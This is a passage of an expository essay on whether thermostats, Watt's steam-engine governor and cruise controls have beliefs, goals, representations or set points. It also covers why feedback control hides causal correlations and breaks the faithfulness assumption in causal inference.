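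Searle takes it as a starting fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so he rejects any theory that implies otherwise. He acknowledges that this is not an argument against McCarthy's claim. He adds that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and that none of this could apply to a "hunk of metal on the wall". He also thinks that the line between the mental and the non-mental must lie in the things themselves. If it depended on the observer, someone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He thinks, much as Jonas might have, that we talk about what machines know because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them in the terms we use for our own minds.

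In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied ascribing beliefs to all machinery, including telephones and light switches. He thought a belief was worth ascribing only when doing so was the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. His example was telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool" it into thinking that the room is too hot. He also compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member, but a theory of numbers would be worse if it left out 0 and 1.

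This answers the complaint that beliefs would be everywhere, but not Searle's main point, because an ascription can be useful without being literally true. McCarthy's own standard is stricter than usefulness. He says an ascription is legitimate when it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person. If a person believes a room is too cold, we can expect her to look for a sweater, complain, or refuse to sit by the window, depending on what else she believes and wants. We can expect a thermostat only to turn on the heat. Saying that it believes the room is too cold therefore gives much less information, so McCarthy's standard supports at most a very thin kind of belief.

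### Prediction, and what the device must contain

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the most developed defence of such ascriptions. It describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second is to assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on springs or batteries. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional strategy, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, to be a believer is just to behave in ways that this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

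If a thing has beliefs whenever we can predict its behaviour by attributing them, then everything seems to qualify. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this supposition predicts nothing we did not already know. But engineers can also predict what a thermostat will do without attributing beliefs to it, and Dennett does not want whether something has beliefs to depend on how clever the observer is.

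He answers with a story about Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every human movement without thinking of us as having minds. They could predict the exact finger motions of a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. So using the intentional strategy is optional, but whether it works is objective.

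Thermostats show a modest pattern of this kind. McCarthy notes that the beliefs he ascribes to them stay the same across many mechanisms for measuring temperature. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and Bennett doubts that any single physiological explanation covers just those cases. That gives the observer a reason to group them by what the animal wants and thinks. An individual thermostat fails this test, because one circuit explains every time it switches. Thermostats as a class do better, since they share no single mechanism, but what they have in common is that they switch the heat on when the room is cold, which we can predict from their design without mentioning beliefs.

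These philosophers also ascribe different beliefs to the thermostat, and the difference matters for causal knowledge. McCarthy's list includes no belief about what heating does. When his thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it sends the furnace a message to that effect. Dennett is willing, half in jest, to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, including that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses the thermostat to illustrate the general pattern of a system doing what it thinks will bring about what it wants. His thermostat "thinks" that closing the switch will make the room warmer.

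These ascriptions differ in the case of the reversed heater, where the thermostat is connected to a cooler. On McCarthy's list, the thermostat has no false beliefs, since it correctly believes and reports that the room is too cold. On the longer lists, it has a false belief about what its switch does, and it keeps that belief as the room gets colder. A rational agent with the same evidence would give the belief up. The intentional strategy therefore predicts the thermostat's behavior well only while the heater heats, which is a reason not to credit the thermostat with a belief about heaters.

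Dennett thinks that even his short list attributes too much to the thermostat, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He suggests replacing the specific terms with letters, so that the thermostat can believe that A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F it should do K. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch, so its states are about temperature only because of its present connections.

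Now suppose that engineers give the thermostat more connections to the world. They add an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. They give it enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also have it buy the fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm. It also becomes harder to move the device to different surroundings without changing its internal state. Dennett concludes that a long series of steps leads from the thermostat to us, with "no magic moment" at which representation begins.

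This argument is persuasive about the content of beliefs, which does become less arbitrary as the links multiply. It is a weaker defence of the simple thermostat, whose beliefs could be about water, trains or anything else, given a suitable sensor. Dennett calls the thermostat as "degenerate" a case as could hold our attention for long, and says we can learn very little from its inner workings about those of a human being.

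### Whose reasons explain the wiring

Dennett's criterion depends on how well a system behaves, regardless of its history, but Fred Dretske considered history essential. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tried to show how the meaning of an internal state can help explain what the state does, using a thermostat as one of his simplest examples.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, until it touches a contact and closes a circuit that lights the furnace. The bend therefore indicates the temperature. But bending the strip with pliers would also light the furnace, so we can explain the ignition physically without mentioning that the bend indicates anything.

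The same strip could have opened a garage door. It lights a furnace because someone connected it to one, and they chose this strip because its bend indicates the temperature. So what the strip indicates helps explain why its bending has that effect. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before its effect, and effects of that kind regularly follow it. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause produce that effect. In his example, the movement of a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For the thermostat, a fall in temperature is the triggering cause of ignition, and the work of the people who designed and installed it is a structuring cause.

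The designer connected the strip to the furnace because she believed that the strip indicated the temperature and that furnaces give off heat, and she wanted a warm room. She would have connected it the same way even if she had been wrong about the strip. The reasons for the wiring are hers, not the device's. This explains why it is natural to say that the thermostat turns on the heat *because* the room is cold, and why saying so does not attribute reasons to the thermostat.

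Dretske thought that learning could make reasons a system's own. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's conditions with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them palatable, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The connection forms partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. Nobody else had to know about this correlation and wire the bird to use it, so Dretske was willing to say that the bird eats because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

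According to Butlin, Dennett objected that Dretske had not made clear why the connection must come from learning, rather than from evolution or design. One possible answer is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer, presumably because something inside the plant tracks the season. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying. He thinks a better one might appeal to autonomy, meaning some independence from what a system's designers knew. He then accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument.

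A thermostat that learned would help to test the proposal. Suppose the factory ships one without fixing what it does when the strip bends. It tries heating and cooling, and keeps whichever brings the reading closer to the set point. It would pass the reversed-heater test if it kept trying both, and it seems to meet Dretske's conditions, because the strip comes to control the heater through the device's own successes. But the owner would still choose the set point, and the designer would still have decided that closeness to it counts as success. Learning would therefore be a much better reason to say that the thermostat has its own belief than to say that it has its own goal. One might say the same of the bird, since evolution determined which tastes it finds rewarding, but the bird needs food, while the thermostat doesn't need the room to be at any particular temperature.

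Butlin agrees that Dretske's conditions do not guarantee a goal. AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, seems to meet them but has no goal. Butlin would also require a system to learn to produce outputs because of how they affect its later success. The learning thermostat comes closer to meeting this requirement than AlexNet, because its heating changes its later readings.

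Dretske was more skeptical about machines. Dennett quotes him writing in 1985 that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents, and citing Searle with approval. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske still considered genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because nothing artificial could be the product of learning. As Butlin says, this is a strange conclusion, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* had discussed learning in artificial networks.

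### A candle under the sensor

Even if a thermostat has a goal, it is not obvious what the goal is about. Kennaway sets an exercise in which a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, while the temperature outside is 10. A candle placed near the thermostat then keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heating now comes on when the room falls to 15 and goes off when it reaches 16, while the thermostat itself stays between 20 and 21, as before. If the room loses heat at the rate used earlier, it receives about half as much heat as without the candle.

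Anyone who lives there will say that the goal was a room at 20 degrees and that the thermostat is failing. McCarthy likewise tells the child that the candle has fooled the thermostat into a false belief. On another view, nothing has gone wrong. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. If we describe the thermostat in the same way, it controls its sensor's reading, like the earlier controller whose sensor hung near the radiator.

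Experiments favour the second description, at least if a device's goal is whatever it holds steady against interference. The thermostat does nothing to stop the room from cooling by 5 degrees. The same reasoning also applies to the parts inside the device. If someone presses on the metal strip with a finger, the thermostat lets its own temperature drift too, until heat or cold has bent the strip back to the contact. It holds the position of the strip steady most reliably, although people buy thermostats to control the temperature of a room.

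Theories on which a mental state is about whatever causes it face a version of this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls it the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head can cause the thought "dog", it is not clear why the thought means *dog* and not *dog or blow to the head*. Similarly, a warm room can bend the strip away from its contact, and so can a cool room with a candle in it. If the strip's position means *warm room or cool room with a candle*, the candle has not caused a mistake.

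Dretske appealed to function here, holding that a state is about what it has the job of indicating. The candle then causes an error, provided that the strip's job is to indicate the temperature of the room and not just of the air around the strip. On ordinary days, both descriptions fit the strip equally well. We favour the room because the owner wanted it warm, so once again the answer depends on something outside the thermostat.

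Dennett's additions suggest how a device's own workings could do more to determine what its state represents. If a thermostat could also see people shivering, lighting the candle would give it conflicting evidence, because the strip would indicate warmth while the shivering indicated cold. If it used the conflict to correct for the candle, it would be tracking something that both sensors usually depend on. Its state could then plausibly represent the temperature of the room, but no longer that of the strip itself.

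### From having a goal to having interests

Having a goal in the 1943 sense does not imply having interests. The torpedo, for example, destroys itself in achieving its goal. If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 15, the old goal disappears, and the device is no worse off if the room never returns to 20. McCarthy's ascriptions don't imply interests either, because he deliberately ascribes mental qualities one at a time. He thinks intelligent behaviour does not require love and hate, for instance, so a machine may have beliefs and goals without them.

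That a thermostat can work badly does not imply that things can go badly for it. Butlin distinguishes having a goal from having a function, though both provide a standard of success. A heart can perform its function well or poorly, but it is not an agent. Its failure harms the animal, just as a thermostat's failure harms whoever is left cold. Biologists also use the word "goal" in more than one way. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, separates the mid-twentieth-century debate over apparent goal-directedness in living things from the debate over whether non-human animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior", so a positive answer in one does not settle the other.

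In Dennett's strategy, we predict what people will do by first assuming that they want such things as food, comfort and freedom from pain, and then expecting them to believe truths relevant to those desires. For a thermostat, we treat the set point as the desire. This is enough to predict when it will switch, but it isn't evidence that the thermostat would benefit from a warm room. Jonas's account is stricter because it ties having goals to needing things in order to survive, and a thermostat needs nothing from the room it heats.

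A thermostat might also have interests if it had experiences. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers speculated that experience might accompany information wherever it is processed. If so, a thermostat, with its two or three relevant states, might have extremely simple experiences. His suggestion depends on the thermostat's information states, not on its having a goal, so even if he is right, the state that turns on the heat need not feel unpleasant.

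## The steam-engine governor: representation and set points

James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor from windmills in the late eighteenth century to control steam engines. Unlike a thermostat, it has no dial that shows a target value. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether any part of it represents the engine's speed. More recently, Weinberger has argued that it has no set point, although textbooks describe it as holding the engine at a desired speed.

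### How the governor works

A mill engine might drive several looms. When a worker connects another one, the added load slows the engine, which disturbs the looms already running. To prevent this, a person or a device has to let in more steam as the engine slows and less as it speeds up.

Watt's governor controls the engine's speed with a vertical spindle, which the engine turns at a rate proportional to its own speed. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and upward, so the angle between the arms and the spindle grows. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve in the steam pipe and closes the valve as the arms rise, so the engine gets less steam when it speeds up.

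The arms move like a pendulum on a rotating hinge:

θ″ = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the arm angle, s the speed of the spindle in radians per second, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction. One prime marks a rate of change, and two mark an acceleration. The first term drives the arms outward, the second pulls them back down, and the third slows their movement. If the arms come to rest at an angle to the vertical, then cos θ = g/(ls²). With arms 30 centimetres long, the balls hang straight down until the spindle reaches about 55 revolutions per minute. They settle at 34 degrees at 60 revolutions per minute, 45 degrees at 65, and 53 degrees at 70.

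The engine needs an equation too. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use a simple one:

Iω′ = k cos θ − L

The engine's speed is ω, and I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed. L is the load, and k cos θ is the torque, or turning force, that the steam supplies. This torque is greatest when the arms hang down and the valve is fully open. The engine speeds up whenever the steam's torque exceeds the load.

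### Van Gelder's argument

In his 1995 paper "What might cognition be, if not computation?", the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question the idea that minds work like digital computers. He first described how a programmer might solve Watt's problem with a computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, then move the valve and start again. Each step uses numbers that stand for something, such as the current speed or the desired one.

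Watt's governor does the same job without separate steps. The engine, the arms and the valve all move at once, and each continuously affects the others. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like this, and that differential equations might describe it better than programs do.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He accepted a fairly standard definition, on which a representation is a state that stands in for some other state of affairs and so allows the system to respond to it appropriately. But he pointed out that people never mention representations when they explain the governor, and that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough, since many things are correlated without representing each other. He also denied that the two are properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes.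 The argument he considered deepest was that speed and angle are always determining each other, and that representation is too simple a concept for this relationship.

### Bechtel's reply

The best-known answer is in the philosopher William Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), which analyses representation as a relation between what is represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user of that information. In the governor, the user is the valve mechanism. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. If engineers don't use the word "representation" when they explain this, it is because the connection is so easy to see. Someone who did not understand the governor would first need to learn that the arms register the engine's speed.

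Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough for representation, so his analysis includes a user. Including a user also addresses the lag, because a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation-leak detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks because their function is to signal leaks.

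In response to van Gelder's deepest argument, Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it also helps to change. This seems right, since a compass still shows a ship's heading even though the helmsman who steers by it keeps changing that heading.

A weakness of Bechtel's reply is that his conditions are easy to meet. Each rod in the linkage also moves with the engine's speed, and Watt put it there so that the next part could respond to that speed. By the same reasoning, every moving part between the spindle and the valve is a representation. Bechtel can accept this, but then "representation" means little more than a working link in a chain that somebody designed to carry information.

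Later, the philosopher Nielsen examined van Gelder's point about the lag using the equation for the arms. Solving it for the spindle's speed gives

s² = (θ″ + rθ′ + (g/l) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ)

The spindle's speed can be calculated exactly from the arms' angle, its rate of change and its acceleration, but not from the angle alone. If the arms hold steady at 45 degrees, the spindle is turning at 65 revolutions per minute. If they are momentarily still at 45 degrees but accelerating outward at 10 radians per second squared, it is turning at about 78. Nielsen concluded that the equations are compatible with talk of representation because they describe how the representation works.

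This answers the claim that the correlation fails, but it creates a difficulty for Bechtel's emphasis on the user. The arms' movement carries exact information about the speed, but the valve mechanism uses only part of it, because the valve's position depends only on the arms' angle.

Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests that people also hesitate to call the arm angle a representation because the arms push the valve mechanism as well as carry information to it about the engine. Hutson proposes that a part is a representation if its informational role can be separated from its physical form. The governor's arms meet this criterion, because an electric speed sensor and a small motor could do their job. But many other parts would meet it too. For example, a motor that copied the movements of a bicycle's brake lever could replace the brake cable, and few people would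 call a brake cable a representation for that reason.

### A governor that "predicts"

Baltieri and colleagues show that an observer can describe the governor as an agent with beliefs about its engine. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between what an agent senses and what it predicts. The agent can revise its prediction or act to make it come true.

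They begin by writing down a model that the governor might have of its own sensations. In this model, some hidden state of the engine drifts towards a value θ₀ at a certain rate, and the arm angle reports the hidden state with some random noise. They then assume that the drift is extremely fast. The agent's estimate of the hidden state therefore goes straight to θ₀ and stays there, so the only way left to reduce the mismatch is to act. The resulting rule is that the action changes in proportion to −(θ − θ₀). With suitable constants, this is the same as the ordinary equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium:

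ω′ = −(k/I) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀)

Baltieri and colleagues argue that this model does not show that the governor predicts its arm angle. The noise in the model represents an observer's uncertainty, not something in the governor itself. The fast drift is an assumption, and with a slow drift the same mathematics describes an agent that only observes and never acts. They also note that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls. Looking for the model inside the governor is therefore a category mistake, like supposing that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves.

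The value θ₀ is another reason to agree with them. At equilibrium, cos θ₀ = L/k, so the "predicted" angle depends on the load. When a worker connects another loom, the prediction has to change at once, but the governor cannot detect the new loom until the engine slows down, so the person doing the mathematics supplies the new prediction.

Their argument gives strong reason not to infer an internal model from the fact that a system behaves as if it had one. It is less effective against Bechtel, who points to a particular physical part and its use. It also leaves open whether brains contain such models, though it shows that successfully describing brains as if they did is poor evidence that they do.

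### What evidence could decide

Everyone in this dispute accepts the same equations, so experiments on the governor are unlikely to settle it. Suppose someone props the arms up with a stick while the engine is running slowly. Bechtel and van Gelder would both predict that the valve closes and the engine slows further. Bechtel can say that the valve mechanism is using a false representation of the speed, and van Gelder can say that the stick has fixed the value of one variable.

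If a mechanic fits the linkage backwards, rising arms open the valve. An engine that runs slightly too fast then gets more steam, which makes it run faster still. The governor therefore fails the reversed-heater test, as the thermostat did. But the angle of the arms still tracks the engine's speed as well as before. So even if Bechtel is right that the angle represents the speed, it does not represent the fact that more steam makes the engine go faster. That fact is merely built into the direction in which the linkage moves the valve.

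The dispute was originally about brains, and evidence can help there. Bechtel calls the arm angle a very low-level representation and distinguishes it from the higher-level kind that planning may require, where a person takes account of things that are not present. Hutson similarly says that a system that anticipates changes needs access to states that are not immediately available. The governor never faces this problem, because its engine is always attached. Experimenters can remove something and test whether an animal still behaves appropriately towards it. If the animal does, some state inside it must be carrying the information.

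In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) presents his view that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis. He and Robert Port had already conceded that such systems leave plenty of room for representation. The disagreement about the governor is therefore a poor guide to the disagreement about minds. Isaac argues that intuitions about simple devices like the governor have had too much influence, and proposes comparing cognition with the MONIAC instead, a hydraulic computer in which flows of water model flows of money through an economy. This seems a better test case for representation, since economists could use the machine to study an economy it was not connected to.

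### Two causal graphs for one bathtub

Weinberger focuses more on what the governor does than on representation. He uses a method that Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for finding the direction of causation in a set of equations. Some quantities are fixed from outside the system, and the order in which the others can be solved for gives the order of causation. For instance, the temperature and volume of a gas determine its pressure in a sealed container, but its temperature and pressure determine its volume under a movable piston. The same gas law holds in both cases.

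With Yumi Iwasaki, Simon later extended this method to systems that are still changing, and Weinberger takes his bathtub example from them. Suppose the tap supplies 10 litres a minute and the drain lets out half a litre a minute for every centimetre of depth. The water settles at 20 centimetres. If someone then doubles the size of the drain, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute and the water starts to fall. If each centimetre of depth holds 5 litres, the outflow is still about 18 litres a minute after one minute. After half an hour it is back to 10, and the water is 10 centimetres deep.

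The size of the drain therefore affects the outflow in the short run but not in the long run, and Weinberger draws a separate causal graph for each. In the short-run graph, inflow and outflow determine how fast the depth is changing, which determines the depth a moment later. The depth determines the pressure at the drain, and the pressure and drain size determine the outflow, which completes a loop. Weinberger gets the equilibrium graph by setting the rate of change of depth to zero and working out the causal order again. In this graph, the inflow determines the outflow directly, because the two must be equal. The outflow and drain size determine the pressure, so the arrow between pressure and outflow is reversed, and the pressure determines the depth.

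Equilibrium graphs are known to fail when someone holds fixed a quantity that would otherwise adjust. Suppose someone uses a hose to hold the water in the enlarged tub at 20 centimetres. According to the equilibrium graph, depth has no effect on outflow, but the outflow will now stay at 20 litres a minute while the tap still supplies 10. Some researchers conclude that these graphs are not properly causal. Weinberger replies that they are valid as long as nobody interferes with the quantities that must be free to change for the system to settle. A plumber can use the tub's graph to predict correctly that a bigger drain will lower the water without permanently increasing the flow.

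### What the governor matches

The governor has the same structure. In the short run, the load and the steam's torque determine how fast the engine's speed is changing. The speed determines the arm angle, and the arm angle determines the steam supply. At equilibrium, the steam's torque must equal the load, so the load determines the steam supply. The steam supply then determines the arm angle, which determines the speed.

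Engine speed is therefore an effect of the load, although the governor is usually said to keep it constant when the load changes. Weinberger points out that the device could not work if the speed were constant. The arms both sense the speed and move the valve, so the engine gets extra steam for an extra loom only if it runs slower. This lasting drop in speed is the same kind of steady shortfall as in the proportionally heated room.

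The size of the effect depends on the linkage. The table gives the spindle's speed, in revolutions per minute, at three loads. The first linkage supplies a torque of 100 cos θ. The second is four times as sensitive to cos θ, and a mechanic has adjusted it to give the same speed at a load of 60. The last column gives the speeds under an integral controller with its set point at that speed.

| Load | Torque from steam | First linkage | More sensitive linkage | Integral control |
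|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 70 | 70 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 61.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |

With the first linkage, the engine's speed varies inversely with the square root of the load, so doubling the load would slow the engine by 29 percent. Weinberger describes this dependence as fairly weak, though a 29 percent drop is not very small. The more sensitive linkage keeps the speed much steadier as the load changes, but it needs more friction or a heavier flywheel to keep the engine from swinging endlessly between too fast and too slow.

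In every row, the steam's torque equals the load, however much the speed has changed. In Weinberger's view, the governor's neglected function is to match supply to demand rather than to fix the speed. If the engine were moved to the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, the arms would settle at the same angle for a given load and the steam's torque would still equal it, but the engine would run at about 40 percent of its former speed.

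The trip also shows that this account is incomplete, because no mill owner would be satisfied with that engine. Steam torque equals load in any engine running at a constant speed, even one without a governor, which slows under a heavier load until the forces balance. Watt's governor achieves this match with a much smaller drop in speed. Weinberger accepts that a limited range of speeds is desirable and says that both functions matter. He is right that the textbook description is inaccurate, but people installed governors to keep the change in speed small.

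### Whether the governor has a set point

Textbook equations for the governor do contain a "desired" speed. Weinberger argues that this number does not refer to anything in the machine. Near the engine's usual speed, a rule such as the following describes the governor quite well:

torque from steam = 2(70 − speed) + 60

The governor's rule can be written as 2(70 − speed) + 60, which suggests a set point of 70 revolutions per minute, or as 2(65 − speed) + 70, which suggests 65. Both equal 200 − 2 × speed, so they are the same rule. The engine settles at 70 when the load is 60, at 65 when it is 70, and at 60 when it is 80. An observer can call any of these the desired speed and treat the others as deviations, and the governor's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

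An integral controller, by contrast, acts on its accumulated error, so one with a set point of 70 returns the engine to 70 whatever the load, provided that the engine settles and has enough steam. Replacing 70 with 65 would make the engine return to 65, and no change to the rule's other constants would cancel the effect. Weinberger concludes that an integral controller has a set point in a sense that a proportional one does not. An integral controller must keep track of how far the engine has been from a particular value in order to work at all.

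This makes part of the dispute about goals testable. An experimenter can vary the load and see whether the speed always returns to the same value. If it does, that value is a property of the governor and its engine; otherwise, the "desired speed" reflects what the owner wants or how the textbook author chose to write the equation. The 1943 definition of purpose, on which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour, is hard to apply to Watt's governor because that distance depends on which speed the observer picks as the goal.

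The distinction between proportional and integral control does not exactly match the distinction between having a set point and lacking one. An ordinary on-off thermostat does not add up past errors, yet it keeps returning the room to the same narrow range of temperatures in mild and cold weather, and an experimenter could easily find that range. An electronic proportional controller might also store the number 20 and subtract each reading from it, even though the room settles at 18. Someone who opened the controller would find a target that was not evident from the room's behaviour. Weinberger's argument is convincing for Watt's governor, which has no part that stores a target.

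Weinberger's own bathtub example shows that a system can add up past errors without having a goal. The depth of the water is a running total of inflow minus outflow, and after any change to the drain, the outflow returns to exactly the inflow rate of 10 litres a minute. Formally, the tub is an integral controller of its outflow, with the inflow as its set point, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to drain at 10 litres a minute. Kennaway's requirement that a controller draw on a source of energy excludes the tub, as would a requirement that the target be a signal rather than the flow of water itself. Both requirements come from outside Weinberger's test, which can show that a particular value belongs to a system but not that reaching this value is the system's goal.

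Physiologists face a harder version of the same question. Blood pressure and body temperature vary over the day and rise with exertion, and some researchers, including Weinberger, think the body adjusts them to meet changing demands rather than holding them at fixed values. When blood pressure rises during exercise, the mechanism controlling it may resemble Watt's governor and have no set point, or it may have a set point that signals from elsewhere in the body have raised. Measuring the pressure alone will not distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would have to disturb the pressure without triggering the signals that might move the set point, then see whether the pressure returned to its earlier value.

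## Cruise control: why a working controller hides cause and effect

Physiologists have to disturb a person's blood pressure to learn how the body controls it, because just watching a well-controlled quantity reveals little. A car is a simpler example. The economist Nick Rowe, in a blog post that Henry Farrell quotes in the Washington Monthly, imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a skilled driver hold a constant speed over hills. The driver presses the accelerator down on the climbs and lets it up on the descents, and the speed never changes. The passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed. The passenger would see the same thing if a cruise control replaced the driver, and could make the same mistake.

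### Correlations in a simulated controller

Kennaway measured how misleading such observations can be by simulating an integral controller. Cruise controls often use this kind of control, usually with a proportional term added. The equations are

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

In a car, P is the speed, R the set speed, O the throttle's contribution to the speed, and D the contribution of the hills and everything else. The second equation greatly simplifies the car by adding the two contributions without any delay. Kennaway held R at zero, which means he measured speed relative to the set speed. He set the gain k to 100, so the controller could correct a sudden disturbance in about a hundredth of a second. He let D vary randomly but smoothly over a second or so. Each run lasted 1,000 seconds.

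| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle and speed | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Hills and speed | Yes | 0.043 |
| Hills and throttle | No | −0.999 |

In runs like these, Kennaway counts any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, the speed had no detectable correlation with the hills or the throttle, although it is directly linked to both. The hills and the throttle were almost perfectly correlated, even though the hills affect the throttle only through the speed.

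The controller has no gradient sensor and would open the throttle in the same way for a headwind. An observer who saw the −0.999 might still look for such a sensor in the car, or mistakenly conclude that the controller detects hills.

### Where the zero comes from

With R at zero, the first equation becomes dO/dt = −kP, so the speed error is proportional to how fast the throttle is moving. Kennaway proves that a quantity that stays within limits has, over a long enough time, no correlation with its own rate of change. The proof uses the average of O × dO/dt, which equals half the change in O² over the drive, divided by the drive's duration. This average is zero if the throttle ends where it began, and otherwise approaches zero as the drive gets longer.

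One can also see this on a single hill. The throttle passes through each position twice, once while opening and once while closing. The car is slightly too slow the first time and slightly too fast the second, so its average speed is the same at every throttle position.

The other two correlations follow from this one. Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the variance of D is the variance of P plus the variance of O. The correlation between hills and speed is then the standard deviation of the speed divided by that of the disturbance. In Kennaway's run the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the speed, so this correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation between hills and throttle is −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999. The small correlation between hills and speed therefore measures how imperfect the controller is.

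These results don't depend on choosing the gain carefully. With a gain of 50, the correlation would be about 0.09 between hills and speed and about −0.996 between hills and throttle, but throttle and speed would still be uncorrelated. Kennaway also simulated a controller much too slow for its disturbances, like a cruise control on a road full of short bumps. The speed then mostly follows the bumps but still doesn't correlate with the throttle. A short delay between throttle and speed also changes little, even if the observer allows for the delay when comparing them.

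Varying the set speed produces a different misleading pattern. When Kennaway let the set speed vary as much as the disturbance, the throttle had a correlation of 0.717 with the set speed, 0.718 with the actual speed and −0.718 with the disturbance. Its correlation with the error, the only thing it directly depends on, was −0.002.

Statistical measures can miss a causal connection even if, unlike the correlation coefficient, they detect more than straight-line relationships. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If someone varies the voltage smoothly and at random, it is uncorrelated with the current it causes. Frequent measurements reveal the connection, because a plot of current against voltage traces out smooth curves. But if the measurements are further apart than the time over which the voltage varies, the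 plot is a shapeless cloud and no statistical measure will find the connection. Similarly, frequent and very accurate measurements of the car could show that the throttle's movement is proportional to the speed error, but in a good controller that error may be too small to measure.

Passive systems don't hide their causes this way. When a varying force pushes a ball in a bowl, the ball's position and the restoring force both vary with the push, so all three are correlated.

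### The faithfulness assumption

These results matter for causal inference, the attempt to work out causal graphs from data. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) explains two assumptions on which its standard methods rest. The causal Markov condition is, roughly, that variables with no causal connection are not correlated. This condition alone cannot show that an arrow is missing, because a graph that connects every variable to every other is compatible with any data. The methods therefore also assume the converse, called the faithfulness condition, that causally connected variables are correlated. An algorithm can then remove the arrow between two variables when it finds no correlation between them.

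Faithfulness can fail, as in Weinberger's example of someone whose exercise burns calories but also makes them eat more. If the two effects are exactly equal, exercise has no net effect on their calorie balance. The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact equality would be an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose exercise directly changes the calorie balance by α and appetite by β, and appetite changes the calorie balance by γ. The effects cancel only if α = −βγ, and numbers picked at random have zero probability of satisfying that equation exactly. *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (2025) repeats the argument for a family of models in which variables depend on their own past.

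The argument fails for controllers, because the throttle and the speed are uncorrelated at every positive gain, without the parameters having to satisfy any equation. There is only one path from throttle to speed, so there are no separate effects to cancel. A designer or evolution has also selected the system for holding something steady. The blog post *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives students the sentence "Feedback is a mechanism for persistently violating faithfulness" to discuss.

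In Kennaway's car, throttle and speed are uncorrelated overall, but among moments with the same D they are perfectly correlated, because P = O + D. Standard algorithms for inferring causes treat this pattern as a sign of two independent causes with a common effect. Given a record long enough to detect the 0.043 correlation between speed and hills, such an algorithm would conclude that the throttle and the speed cause the hills. Given a shorter record, it would connect the hills to the throttle and leave the speed unconnected.

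### Replies from causal inference

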